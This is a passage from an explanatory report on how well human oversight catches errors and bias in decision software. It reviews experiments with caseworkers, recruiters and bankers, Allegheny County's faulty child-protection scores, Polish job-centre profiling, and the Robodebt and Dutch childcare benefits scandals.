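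Gosciak and colleagues conclude that unused correct suggestions are a much larger problem than wrong ones that people follow, given how good chatbots are likely to become. They are right about the numbers. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time on a mix of questions like these 35, caseworkers reject or overlook about 244 correct suggestions in 1,000, while wrong suggestions spoil only about 20 answers that would otherwise have been right. But a client whose caseworker ignores a correct suggestion usually gets the answer she would have got before the office had a chatbot, whereas one whose caseworker abandons a correct answer is worse off because of the chatbot. An office can reasonably accept the second kind of mistake in exchange for many more right answers, but it should know that it is doing so.

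The experiment may overstate the damage. The researchers chose the most plausible wrong suggestions and asked caseworkers not to look anything up, though at work they could check the manual. Thirty-seven percent of participants failed a check that they were reading carefully, but the results were similar without them. Most of the evidence about wrong suggestions comes from people whose chatbot was often wrong. The 51 caseworkers with the best chatbots saw at most two wrong suggestions, and 19 of them saw none. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a caseworker treats the first mistake after months of correct answers.

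### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Discrimination is harder to find in a single decision than a factual error, because a recruiter who prefers one candidate to another may have good reasons. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) studied discrimination for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. Their participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

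The researchers first had 528 other people do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train software that predicted how well a person would do at either task. The fair version used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. The discriminatory version also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They could earn more by choosing people who had done more sums or repaid more. A third of the professionals had no software, a third had the fair version and a third the discriminatory one.

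The researchers told the last group that their software took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the software had graded each characteristic, for instance with a minus sign next to "Female". Yet these professionals followed their software as readily as the others followed the fair version, and rated it as equally fair. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a possible explanation from Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people don't necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm, perhaps because they place the responsibility elsewhere.

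The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the team behind the study, stresses that overseers were just as likely to follow advice from either system. They followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 percent of the time, when tossing a coin would have produced 50 percent, so this finding does not mean that they approved whatever the software proposed. The team's earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both summaries are accurate, because the professionals paid little attention to either system and so treated the two alike.

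In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Rejecting the advice cost the participants money. With the discriminatory software, bankers chose applicants who repaid an average of 110 points on a loan of 100. Following that software would have got them 120, and following the fair version 115. Professionals who cared only about their earnings would therefore have done best to follow the discriminatory version. In later interviews, the 13 participants interviewed generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

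The software's advice changed who got the job or the loan, even though the professionals mostly ignored it. Those with the discriminatory software chose Italians less often than those without software did. The effect on gender is less clear. Without software, the professionals slightly favoured women, and this preference disappeared with the fair version. According to the conference paper, professionals with the discriminatory version discriminated against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report describe a milder change, with a smaller preference for women overall and a bias against women among male professionals. Both accounts rest on the same data, so an independent repetition would be useful.

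Leaving gender and nationality out of the software didn't make the final decisions neutral either. German professionals who used this fair version were still biased against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues also tested a worry Khan raised in 2023, that fair software might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's work would score 7 for quality and a man's 6, and a recruiter hires the man unless the woman is at least 2 points better. If accurate software shows him the true scores, he hires the man. Without it, he might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without software, so the experiment showed no sign of this effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because the professionals hardly used the software and so had little chance to discriminate more precisely with it.

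The professionals also knew little about their own behaviour. Those who said they had relied on the software were no more likely to have followed it than the others. The city may therefore learn very little by asking its caseworkers whether the software influences them.

### Equally good candidates

Biased advice had much more influence in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 528 people completed 1,526 rounds of screening job applicants for 16 occupations, including housekeeper, food preparer, nurse practitioner and construction manager. In each round, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The candidates were all men with about equally good work histories. Their names and affiliations, such as a post in an Asian student association, indicated their race.

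Some rounds had no recommendations, and some had unbiased ones. In the others, a simulated AI favoured either White candidates or candidates from one other group. Wilson and colleagues took some of these biases from tests of real language models. In one condition, for example, 83.5 percent of the recommendations for high-status jobs favoured White over Black candidates. In the most extreme conditions, every recommendation favoured the same group.

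People chose White and other candidates at the same rate when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the AI favoured a group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. They followed the recommendations closely whether the AI's bias matched common stereotypes, such as by favouring White candidates for well-paid jobs, or contradicted them. Participants with hiring experience did no better than those without it. Some people who thought poorly of the recommendations were still influenced by them.

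One likely reason these people followed biased advice so much more than the professionals in Italy and Germany is that their candidates were equally good. Somebody who has to choose three of five similar résumés in four minutes loses nothing by letting the AI break the tie, and doing so isn't unreasonable in any single round. The European applicants differed visibly in education, income and other ways, so the professionals had opinions of their own. The professionals had also stated their preferences before they began, and the researchers had shown these back to them in a table. In a possibly related result, Wilson and colleagues found that participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Neither experiment varied all these conditions, so the explanation remains a guess.

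This comparison is more useful to the city than either result alone. A caseworker is probably most open to the software's influence in borderline files, where the evidence supports either decision. Those are also the files where a reviewer would find it hardest to show that the caseworker was wrong.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice about some groups more readily than advice about others. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term selective adherence for adopting an algorithm's advice because it matches a stereotype. A caseworker who believes that cleaners usually have a second job might accept 1,460 euros for the cleaner without checking, but open the payslip if the software reported the same figure for a trainee librarian.

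Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this, and automation bias, in three experiments. In the first, members of the public received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so the researchers reported no evidence of automation bias.

This finding is limited, because comparing an algorithm with an expert shows only whether people trust machines more than they trust other people. Someone who accepts bad advice equally from both would show no difference but would still be prone to automation bias. The caseworkers in Los Angeles might have abandoned correct answers just as easily if a colleague had made the wrong suggestions. The effect on their clients would have been the same, except that a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to every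 caseworker in the city.

The second experiment, again with members of the public, repeated the first result and added the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect was about the same whether the prediction came from the expert or the algorithm. The algorithm therefore neither created the prejudice nor made decisions as neutral as its supporters might have hoped.

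The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Again there was no sign of automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and biased algorithms.

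That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the second in both its participants and its timing. Civil servants may never have followed advice selectively, perhaps because of their training, or the second experiment's result may have been a fluke. Repeating the experiment with civil servants once memories of the scandal have faded could separate these explanations. Until then, the finding that participants did not defer more to algorithms is better supported, since it appeared in all three experiments. Selective adherence appeared in one of the two experiments that tested for it, and not in the one with civil servants.

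The other studies don't settle this question. The Joint Research Centre's conference paper concludes that professionals followed the discriminatory software more often when its preferences matched their own. But the full report contradicts itself on nationality. According to one passage, the software's bias against Italians influenced Germans more, and according to another, it influenced Italians more. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed biases whether they matched or contradicted stereotypes.

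Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in which police officers followed an algorithm's advice when it matched their professional judgement. This need not involve prejudice, since an officer with sound judgement should be more suspicious of advice that contradicts it, just as the caseworker should check an income of minus 40,000 euros. Relying on this agreement becomes harmful when the officer's judgement and the advice are wrong in the same direction, because then nothing about the case seems to need checking.

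### What one file can show

None of these participants had much chance to learn from their mistakes. The Los Angeles caseworkers answered 45 questions without learning which answers were right, so they could judge their chatbot only by what they already knew, and the questions had been too hard for many of them. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the software's. Feedback seems to have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, who found more defects after seeing the results of their first round.

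Feedback is also easier to provide for some decisions than for others. An expert can mark a caseworker's answer about medical travel costs the same afternoon. A recruiter may learn after a year whether the person he hired does good work, but he never learns how the people he rejected would have done. The city is in a similar position if it hears only from tenants who appeal.

Even perfect feedback on single decisions would not reveal a bias. Suppose a recruiter sees pairs of equally good candidates, one White and one Hispanic, and his software recommends the White candidate 61 percent of the time. This was the average rate for high-status jobs in one of the milder conditions that Wilson and colleagues tested. Each recommendation names a qualified person, so none is wrong. The recruiter would need to tally about 160 recommendations to have an 80 percent chance of telling this software from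 an unbiased one, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the software recommended White candidates 83.5 percent of the time, about 15 would be enough. Real candidates are rarely equally good, so he would need many more, and a way to allow for their qualifications.

The professionals in Italy and Germany had even less evidence that the software influenced them. If strong recommendations raise the chance of choosing the favoured applicant from 50 to 55 percent, they change on average 0.6 of a person's 12 choices, too few for anyone to notice in their own decisions. The researchers could detect the influence because they had almost 17,000 choices, knew every applicant's characteristics and had a comparison group without software. An employer usually has only its own staff's choices, all made with the software.

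Uneven human checks can also harm one group more than another when the software treats both alike. Suppose the city's software wrongly proposes refusing 10 of every 1,000 eligible applicants, both among cleaners and among everyone else. Caseworkers find a high income surprising for most applicants who aren't cleaners and correct 6 of the 10 errors. They find it less surprising for cleaners, whom they suspect of having second jobs, and correct only 3. Then 7 of every 1,000 eligible cleaners wrongly go without the supplement, compared with 4 of every 1,000 other eligible applicants. An audit of the software would correctly find the same error rate for both groups. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend testing the final decisions for fairness as well as the software.

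## Records from decision systems in use

Unlike experimenters, agencies have records of thousands of real decisions made by people who had used the same tool for months. These records usually include the machine's output and the operator's decision, which is enough to count overrides. Some also include what happened after the decision.

But the files never show what would have happened under a different decision. If a court jails a defendant before his trial, it won't find out whether he would have turned up had it released him. The files also don't show whether the decision was right in cases that nobody reopened, such as the cleaner's refusal.

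### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a screening tool at its child protection hotline. Screeners take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether a social worker should investigate. The tool uses county records, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history, to predict whether the authorities will later remove a child from home and whether somebody will call about the child again. It converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the call gets a "mandatory" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

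The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating scores. Some database queries had returned zero where the records held other values, so parts of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. The county disclosed the fault, which let researchers study the effects of errors that would have been unethical to introduce on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off.

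| Calls after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Calls that had the label by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was too low | almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, which was correct or too high | about 30% |

Screeners investigated about twice as many of the calls whose scores were too low. If they had followed the scores blindly, the last two rows would be the same. Among calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, they investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. The social workers' visits suggest that the screeners chose well. When the shown score was 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, but for only 15 percent of the others.

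Screeners corrected inflated scores much less. Except among the highest scores, the results show no comparably clear difference in how they handled inflated and correct scores. An inflated score can bring a social worker to a family that doesn't need one. The county investigated 57 percent of the calls with a mistaken "mandatory" label. That figure doesn't measure how many families were harmed, because screeners may have had other good reasons to investigate, and the county investigated about 45 percent of all calls in the study.

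The recalculated score can also be wrong about a child, because it is only the prediction the tool would have shown if it had worked as specified. Visits are better evidence, but the county made them only for calls that somebody chose to investigate. The county newly accepted 18 percent of investigated families for services before it introduced the tool and 21 percent afterwards. Per 1,000 calls, with 450 investigated, that is a rise from 81 families to about 95. If the mix of calls and the social workers' standards stayed the same, the county probably missed about 14 fewer families than before. But nobody visited the families in the other 550 calls, so the visit records can't show how many of them needed help. The county missed 11 families if one in fifty did, and 55 if one in ten did.

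### Correcting scores without finding the fault

De-Arteaga and colleagues give three likely reasons for the result. The screeners had heard the call, they could open the county's records, which still held the correct history, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The researchers could not vary these conditions to find out which mattered.

This sort of check needs a correct source to consult. The city's caseworker has such a source for a misread digit, but not for the Saturday job the cleaner gave up.

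The result limits the complacency thesis by showing that people don't inevitably defer to a machine they use every day. The screeners worked with real families for up to 17 months after the tool's introduction and overrode about a third of its "mandatory" labels, even though they needed approval to do so. But the tool differed from the machines in most of the complacency research. It predicted uncertain events, the county did not expect screeners to follow it every time, and screeners still had to take the call and reach a decision. In the flight simulation, by contrast, a system monitored the gauges while people did something else. We can infer little from the Allegheny evidence about a caseworker who only approves letters that the software has already written.

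It is also unclear how much the screeners used the score. Among calls that met the criteria for the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this to the tool. But if the displayed score had caused the whole rise, the share should have stayed near 58 percent for calls whose scores were far too low, and it apparently didn't. Perhaps the tool's arrival made screeners read the records more carefully, or the fault affected families whose history was obvious from the file. A screener who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would have appeared to correct its errors without suspecting there were any.

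The screeners seem to have compensated for the fault one call at a time without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have found it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. They add that such a display might also have discouraged screeners from opening the original records, and then the screeners would have missed more. When screeners departed from a wrong score, this looked like the ordinary disagreement the county expected. A human check can therefore prevent some of the harm from a fault while the managers remain unaware of the fault.

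That protection may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who start work after the tool was introduced would do as well, since they would never have practised reading the records without a score. Bainbridge earlier reported the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

### Half a percent in Poland

Polish counsellors overrode their software far less often. In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles" by scoring the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which in practice offered most of them nothing, and they had no right of appeal. Counsellors could change the assigned profile.

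Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to a letter the labour ministry sent to job centres in 2015, cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. A later figure is given only as fewer than 4 percent, so the share may have risen after the first year or so, but it remained low. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people in 2014, and at 0.58 percent would have changed the profiles of one or two of them. Just under half of the counsellors had ever changed a profile.

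Like the city's 4,000 overrides, such a count could result from either an accurate program or complacent counsellors. Other evidence about the job centres suggests that neither explanation is complete.

Changing a profile took effort and carried some risk for the counsellor, who had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning in green that it registered all changes. Counsellors had little time, too. The average interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and in 2015 most took no more than four. A counsellor could therefore have checked a profile, concluded that it was wrong and left it alone. This third explanation for the low count of changes differs from complacency, but the person still ends up with the wrong profile.

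The job centres didn't seem to trust the program much either. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, reports that in the government's evaluation, 44 percent of the centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. The answers came from offices, so they don't show what each counsellor thought, but they make it hard to treat the lack of overrides as approval.

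Counsellors could also influence the result before the program calculated it. They decided how to phrase a question, whether to ask it, and which preset answer came closest to what the person had said. One question, about obstacles to finding work, had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition", or ask about health problems until something on the list applied. A counsellor might also make sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the program calculated.

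*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article published by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes similar differences among clerks. Many treated the computer's result as final, some treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. If a clerk chose answers to get the profile they wanted, the database recorded that the clerk agreed with the program. The count of changed profiles therefore understates how much clerks influenced the results, for better or worse.

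Even an auditor who reopened the files would have struggled to calculate an error rate. She could check a person's age or work history, but no independent fact established which profile that person belonged in. The ministry had tuned the scoring formula to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others. A person near a boundary could therefore be in the third profile because of how the ministry wanted to divide the unemployed, rather than anything a counsellor could have checked.

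The ministry feared that unemployed people would cheat, so it advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its preset answers from them. As a result, they could not see when a counsellor had ticked the wrong box. One person told the researchers that the questions came without warning and that they didn't know which profile they had received.

### Judges who often disagree

A high override rate is just as hard to interpret, because it can look like good independent judgment even when the overrides cause harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews evidence from American courts, where some judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In several jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead, which raised detention rates. Judges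 also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened the racial gap in detention.

The direction of the overrides matters as well as their number, and it varies from place to place, so an agency can't assume that its staff will err towards caution or towards leniency. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where clerical errors had made some recommendations too lenient and others too harsh. Judges tended to discount the mistakenly harsh ones and were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. The Allegheny screeners did roughly the reverse: they were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

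When a judge ignores a recommendation to release a defendant, he stays in jail, and nobody learns whether he would have been arrested again. The records therefore lack outcomes for the overrides that Green criticises most, although they do show the mistake when a judge ignores a warning and releases someone who is then arrested again. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from defendants who appear similar and whom other judges released, but they must assume that the two groups really are similar. The racial gap among people with the same score is easier to establish because measuring it does not require outcomes, though a judge may also have known something that the score left out.

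Green mainly criticises laws and guidelines that rely on human oversight as a safeguard. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having somebody sign the decisions. Fourteen emphasise that people keep their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" oversight without setting a standard for what is meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches assume people can reliably recognise when a machine is wrong, and that most research contradicts this assumption. He cites London police officers who judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

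The second flaw he identifies is that these policies make matters worse by reassuring people. An agency can adopt a poor tool because a person will check it, and then blame that person when something goes wrong. In one of his examples, Allegheny County's human services department argued that its tool had few, if any, unintended adverse effects because workers were willing to use their discretion.

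Green acknowledges that the Allegheny study goes against most of his evidence, and the study partly supports the department. But the department's argument needed the study's evidence, which became available only because someone recalculated thousands of scores. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed human check works, and obtain public approval before they start. One can accept his demand for evidence while being more optimistic about people than he is. A rule that merely requires a human decision doesn't distinguish checks that work from those that don't.

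### A duty to justify disagreement

The Dutch municipality that uses Avola, the welfare rule engine, stresses to the public in its online register of algorithms that Avola decides nothing and that the caseworker has the final say. Green criticises this kind of reassurance. De Troya and colleagues used a hazard analysis to work out how the caseworker's final say might fail as a safeguard. They named a loss to prevent, such as an eligible person going without benefits, and mapped who controls and informs whom. Then they looked for actions that could lead to the loss and constructed scenarios in which someone might take them.

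In the scenario with the outdated record, they trace the loss to three levels: a technical error, a caseworker who misses it, and an organisation that trusts legal software too much. Time pressure and having to justify any disagreement could make the caseworker even less likely to stop the refusal.

This describes harm that could happen but that nobody observed. None of the participants was a caseworker who used Avola, so the study can't show whether caseworkers ever approve a recommendation they doubt, or how often.

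Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name the written justification as one reason why Polish counsellors left profiles unchanged, which is some evidence for the mechanism. In Allegheny County, screeners overrode many "mandatory" labels although a supervisor had to approve each override, which suggests that the mechanism isn't decisive. But the screeners had heard the call themselves and were used to deciding without a score, while many of the Polish counsellors had four minutes and a form to fill in. The two agencies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the duty to justify contributed. A municipality could learn more by suspending the duty in a few randomly chosen teams and establishing the correct answer in a sample of files from those teams and from the rest.

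People outside the municipality have even less information. The register's only entry for each of the two assessments, one of Avola's effects on privacy and one of its effects on fundamental rights, was "Yes", meaning that it had been done. Municipal staff helped De Troya and colleagues obtain the fundamental rights assessment, which mentioned legal tests of the software without describing them. An ombudsman who received the cleaner's complaint could read that a caseworker had made the final decision, but not how often caseworkers disagree with Avola or how often they are right when they do.

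## Inquiries into systems that applied a wrong rule consistently

An agency's files usually record its staff's decisions but rarely show what its managers knew. A public inquiry can often find this out because it can demand emails and legal advice and question officials under oath. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) did so in Australia, where the government had used a faulty calculation to charge hundreds of thousands of people with welfare debts. In the Netherlands, a parliamentary committee investigated why the tax authority had made parents repay their entire childcare allowance, often because of innocent mistakes. Both agencies applied a wrong rule consistently, so repeating a calculation under the same rule could not reveal the fault. Many people found it in other ways, but both systems continued for years.

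### A debt created by averaging

Australia calculates income support by the fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. Recipients report their earnings each fortnight, and their benefit falls once they earn more than a threshold. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, looked for people who had reported too little by comparing recipients' reports with the yearly earnings that employers had declared to the tax office.

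A yearly figure doesn't show when somebody earned the money. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the system spread the figure evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. If the average was higher than a recipient could earn without losing benefit, the department recorded an overpayment and demanded repayment.

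Suppose a waitress earns 1,600 dollars a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims no benefit. Then the café closes, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of 500 dollars a fortnight. In this simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above 100 dollars a fortnight. She earns 13 × 1,600 = 20,800 dollars over the year, an average of 800 dollars a fortnight.

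| Per fortnight | While she has a job | While she has none |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none claimed | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | $0 | $350 |

The department therefore claims 350 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights without work, or 4,550 dollars, although the waitress reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The scheme's 10 percent penalty brings the demand to 5,005 dollars.

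Averaging would have been correct if she had earned 800 dollars every fortnight, but few recipients have such steady earnings. According to an article on the policy site Austaxpolicy, the share of recipients with a stable income over a financial year ranged from less than 3 percent to 10 percent, depending on the benefit. More than 90 percent of the others had periods when their income was over 100 dollars a fortnight above or below their own average. Some people had reported too little income and did owe money, but it was impossible to tell from the average alone who they were or how much they owed.

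The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or failed to match an employer's name and counted the same earnings twice. Even if programmers had fixed these faults, the waitress would still have received her demand, because in her case the software did what the department had specified.

### How the check passed to the recipient

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but a mismatch used to only prompt staff to review the file. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the mismatch, required the employer to provide more specific payment records. After the national launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. It expected to handle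 most cases entirely online, with little or no work by its staff.

Recipients now had to disprove the debt themselves. If they didn't reply, or if they logged in and confirmed the yearly total, the system averaged their earnings. The waitress could have triggered the debt by truthfully confirming that she had earned $20,800, and the department didn't warn people that this could happen.

Disproving a debt was hard. The department's notices did not explain how it had calculated the debts. It went back as much as five years, although its website told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, and it wrote to former recipients at addresses they might have left years before. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people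 made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those subject to the online system.

The remaining staff may not have been free to correct mistakes. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection published by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia, includes a whistleblower's allegation from January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The department publicly called the claims incorrect but also introduced a manual check, which the commission regarded as a tacit admission that some of the staff's concerns were valid.

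Operator complacency can explain little of this, because in most cases no officer read the file. The share of errors caught depended mainly on how many recipients received the letter, understood it and could find their old payslips.

### Warnings before and after the launch

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, expressed concern that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and the department's policy staff advised that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal sent to a cabinet committee the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary.

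If the full scheme had the same results as the pilots, about 60 percent of its reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate because they were based on averaging. The department launched the scheme nationally without properly evaluating the pilots.

Staff objected as well. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor and a help desk in early 2016 with her concerns about averaged income. She retired in mid-2017, and The Canberra Times reports that her warnings had gone unheeded. Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, describes anonymous submissions from workers who said that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The workers wrote these after the scheme had collapsed, so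 they are weaker evidence than letters from 2016. But the commission also found that throughout 2016 managers briefed the minister on record numbers of reviews and the resulting savings, and left out the staff's concerns.

By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about wrong debts, and one had reported a young man's suicide. The commission considers that the scheme's unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent then. The department paused the online system to improve it, but did not abandon averaging. According to The New Daily (2024), the public service commissioner later found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she "knew, or ought to have known" that the debts were potentially inaccurate.

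### The Ombudsman and the tribunal

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. An answer published by the Parliament of Australia shows that his office received 331 complaints about the online system's debts between November 2016 and March 2017. That is about one complaint for every 300 people who had an averaged debt by late January. Anyone who judged the scheme by these complaints would have greatly underestimated its harm.

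The Ombudsman's office looked further. It examined the rules in the software and was satisfied that they reflected the law. Its report of April 2017 criticised poor planning and testing, but concluded that the system was "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. The office was right to check the rules against the law, but officials at the Department of Social Services first gave it only a new legal opinion in favour of averaging. When it pressed for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that the scheme had since changed. Ministers and officials then cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics.

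In 2018, the office raised the question of legality again. The Department of Human Services persuaded it not to mention this in its next report, and in April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations. Those recommendations concerned matters such as usability and transparency, so the progress may have been real, but a clearer letter would not have corrected the waitress's debt.

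Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, if they understood what had happened and felt able to. Some members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department carried out the tribunal's orders in these cases but went on averaging other people's income. If it disagreed with the rulings, it should have referred them to the Department of Social Services, which could have considered an appeal. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at this level, which made the rulings easier to ignore.

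According to Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, the tribunal corrected only 0.05 percent of Robodebt errors. Carney, a former tribunal member, had published legal criticisms of averaging. In 2018, his article and a ruling that relied on it prompted the Department of Social Services to consult outside lawyers. In a draft opinion received that August, the lawyers advised that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it.

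When a recipient took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the Department of Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers. In September he advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. The government settled a second court case on that basis, and in November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

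### Refunds and findings

The government refunded 746 million dollars to about 381,000 people and wrote off 1.751 billion dollars in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation. In 2024, a taskforce concluded that 12 public servants, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct, SBS reports.

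The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials preparing the cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to The Mandarin, Wilson had raised concerns about averaging before cabinet approved the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

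### Selection, recovery and suspicion in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, often described as an algorithm scandal, the tax authority used software to score the risk of applications, and its risk profiles included nationality. The scores only helped select applications for staff to check. Other rules determined how much a parent had to repay and how quickly.

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, is mostly about these other rules. The risk profiles were outside the committee's remit, and the Dutch data protection authority investigated the use of nationality separately.

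Under the "all or nothing" approach, a Dutch parent could lose the whole childcare allowance over a small error or shortfall. Suppose a year's childcare costs 10,000 euros, the allowance covers 90 percent and the parent pays the rest, but a mother can prove only 9,900 euros in payments to the provider. A proportionate rule would entitle her to 90 percent of 9,900, or 8,910 euros, so she would repay 90 euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would repay all 9,000 euros.

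The fraud policy made this worse. The authority acted against whole groups of parents, accepting the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones. Officials called this the "80/20" approach. If 80 of 100 parents in a group had broken the rules, the other 20 would face the same action. The authority also denied payment plans to parents it accused of malice or gross negligence. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that the authority treated parents as fraudsters for filling in a document incorrectly or paying too little of their own share.

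A thought experiment that changes one of these causes at a time can help separate their effects, although the inquiry did not measure how much each contributed. If the authority had picked files at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have taken a year's allowance from parents who had made small mistakes, but the burden would have been spread more evenly across nationalities. If it had kept the biased selection but reclaimed only 90 euros from the mother in the example, the scrutiny would still have been discriminatory, but far less ruinous. With a payment plan, she might have been able to repay even the 9,000 euros. The risk model therefore helps to explain which parents were harmed, but most of the severity came from the recovery rule and the fraud policy.

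A more careful official could have done little about the all-or-nothing rule, because the courts upheld full repayment. The committee concluded that the administrative courts had for years applied the law more ruthlessly than it required. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, did not rule against the approach until October 2019. Before that, an auditor who judged cases by the courts' decisions would have counted the demand that the mother repay 9,000 euros as correct.

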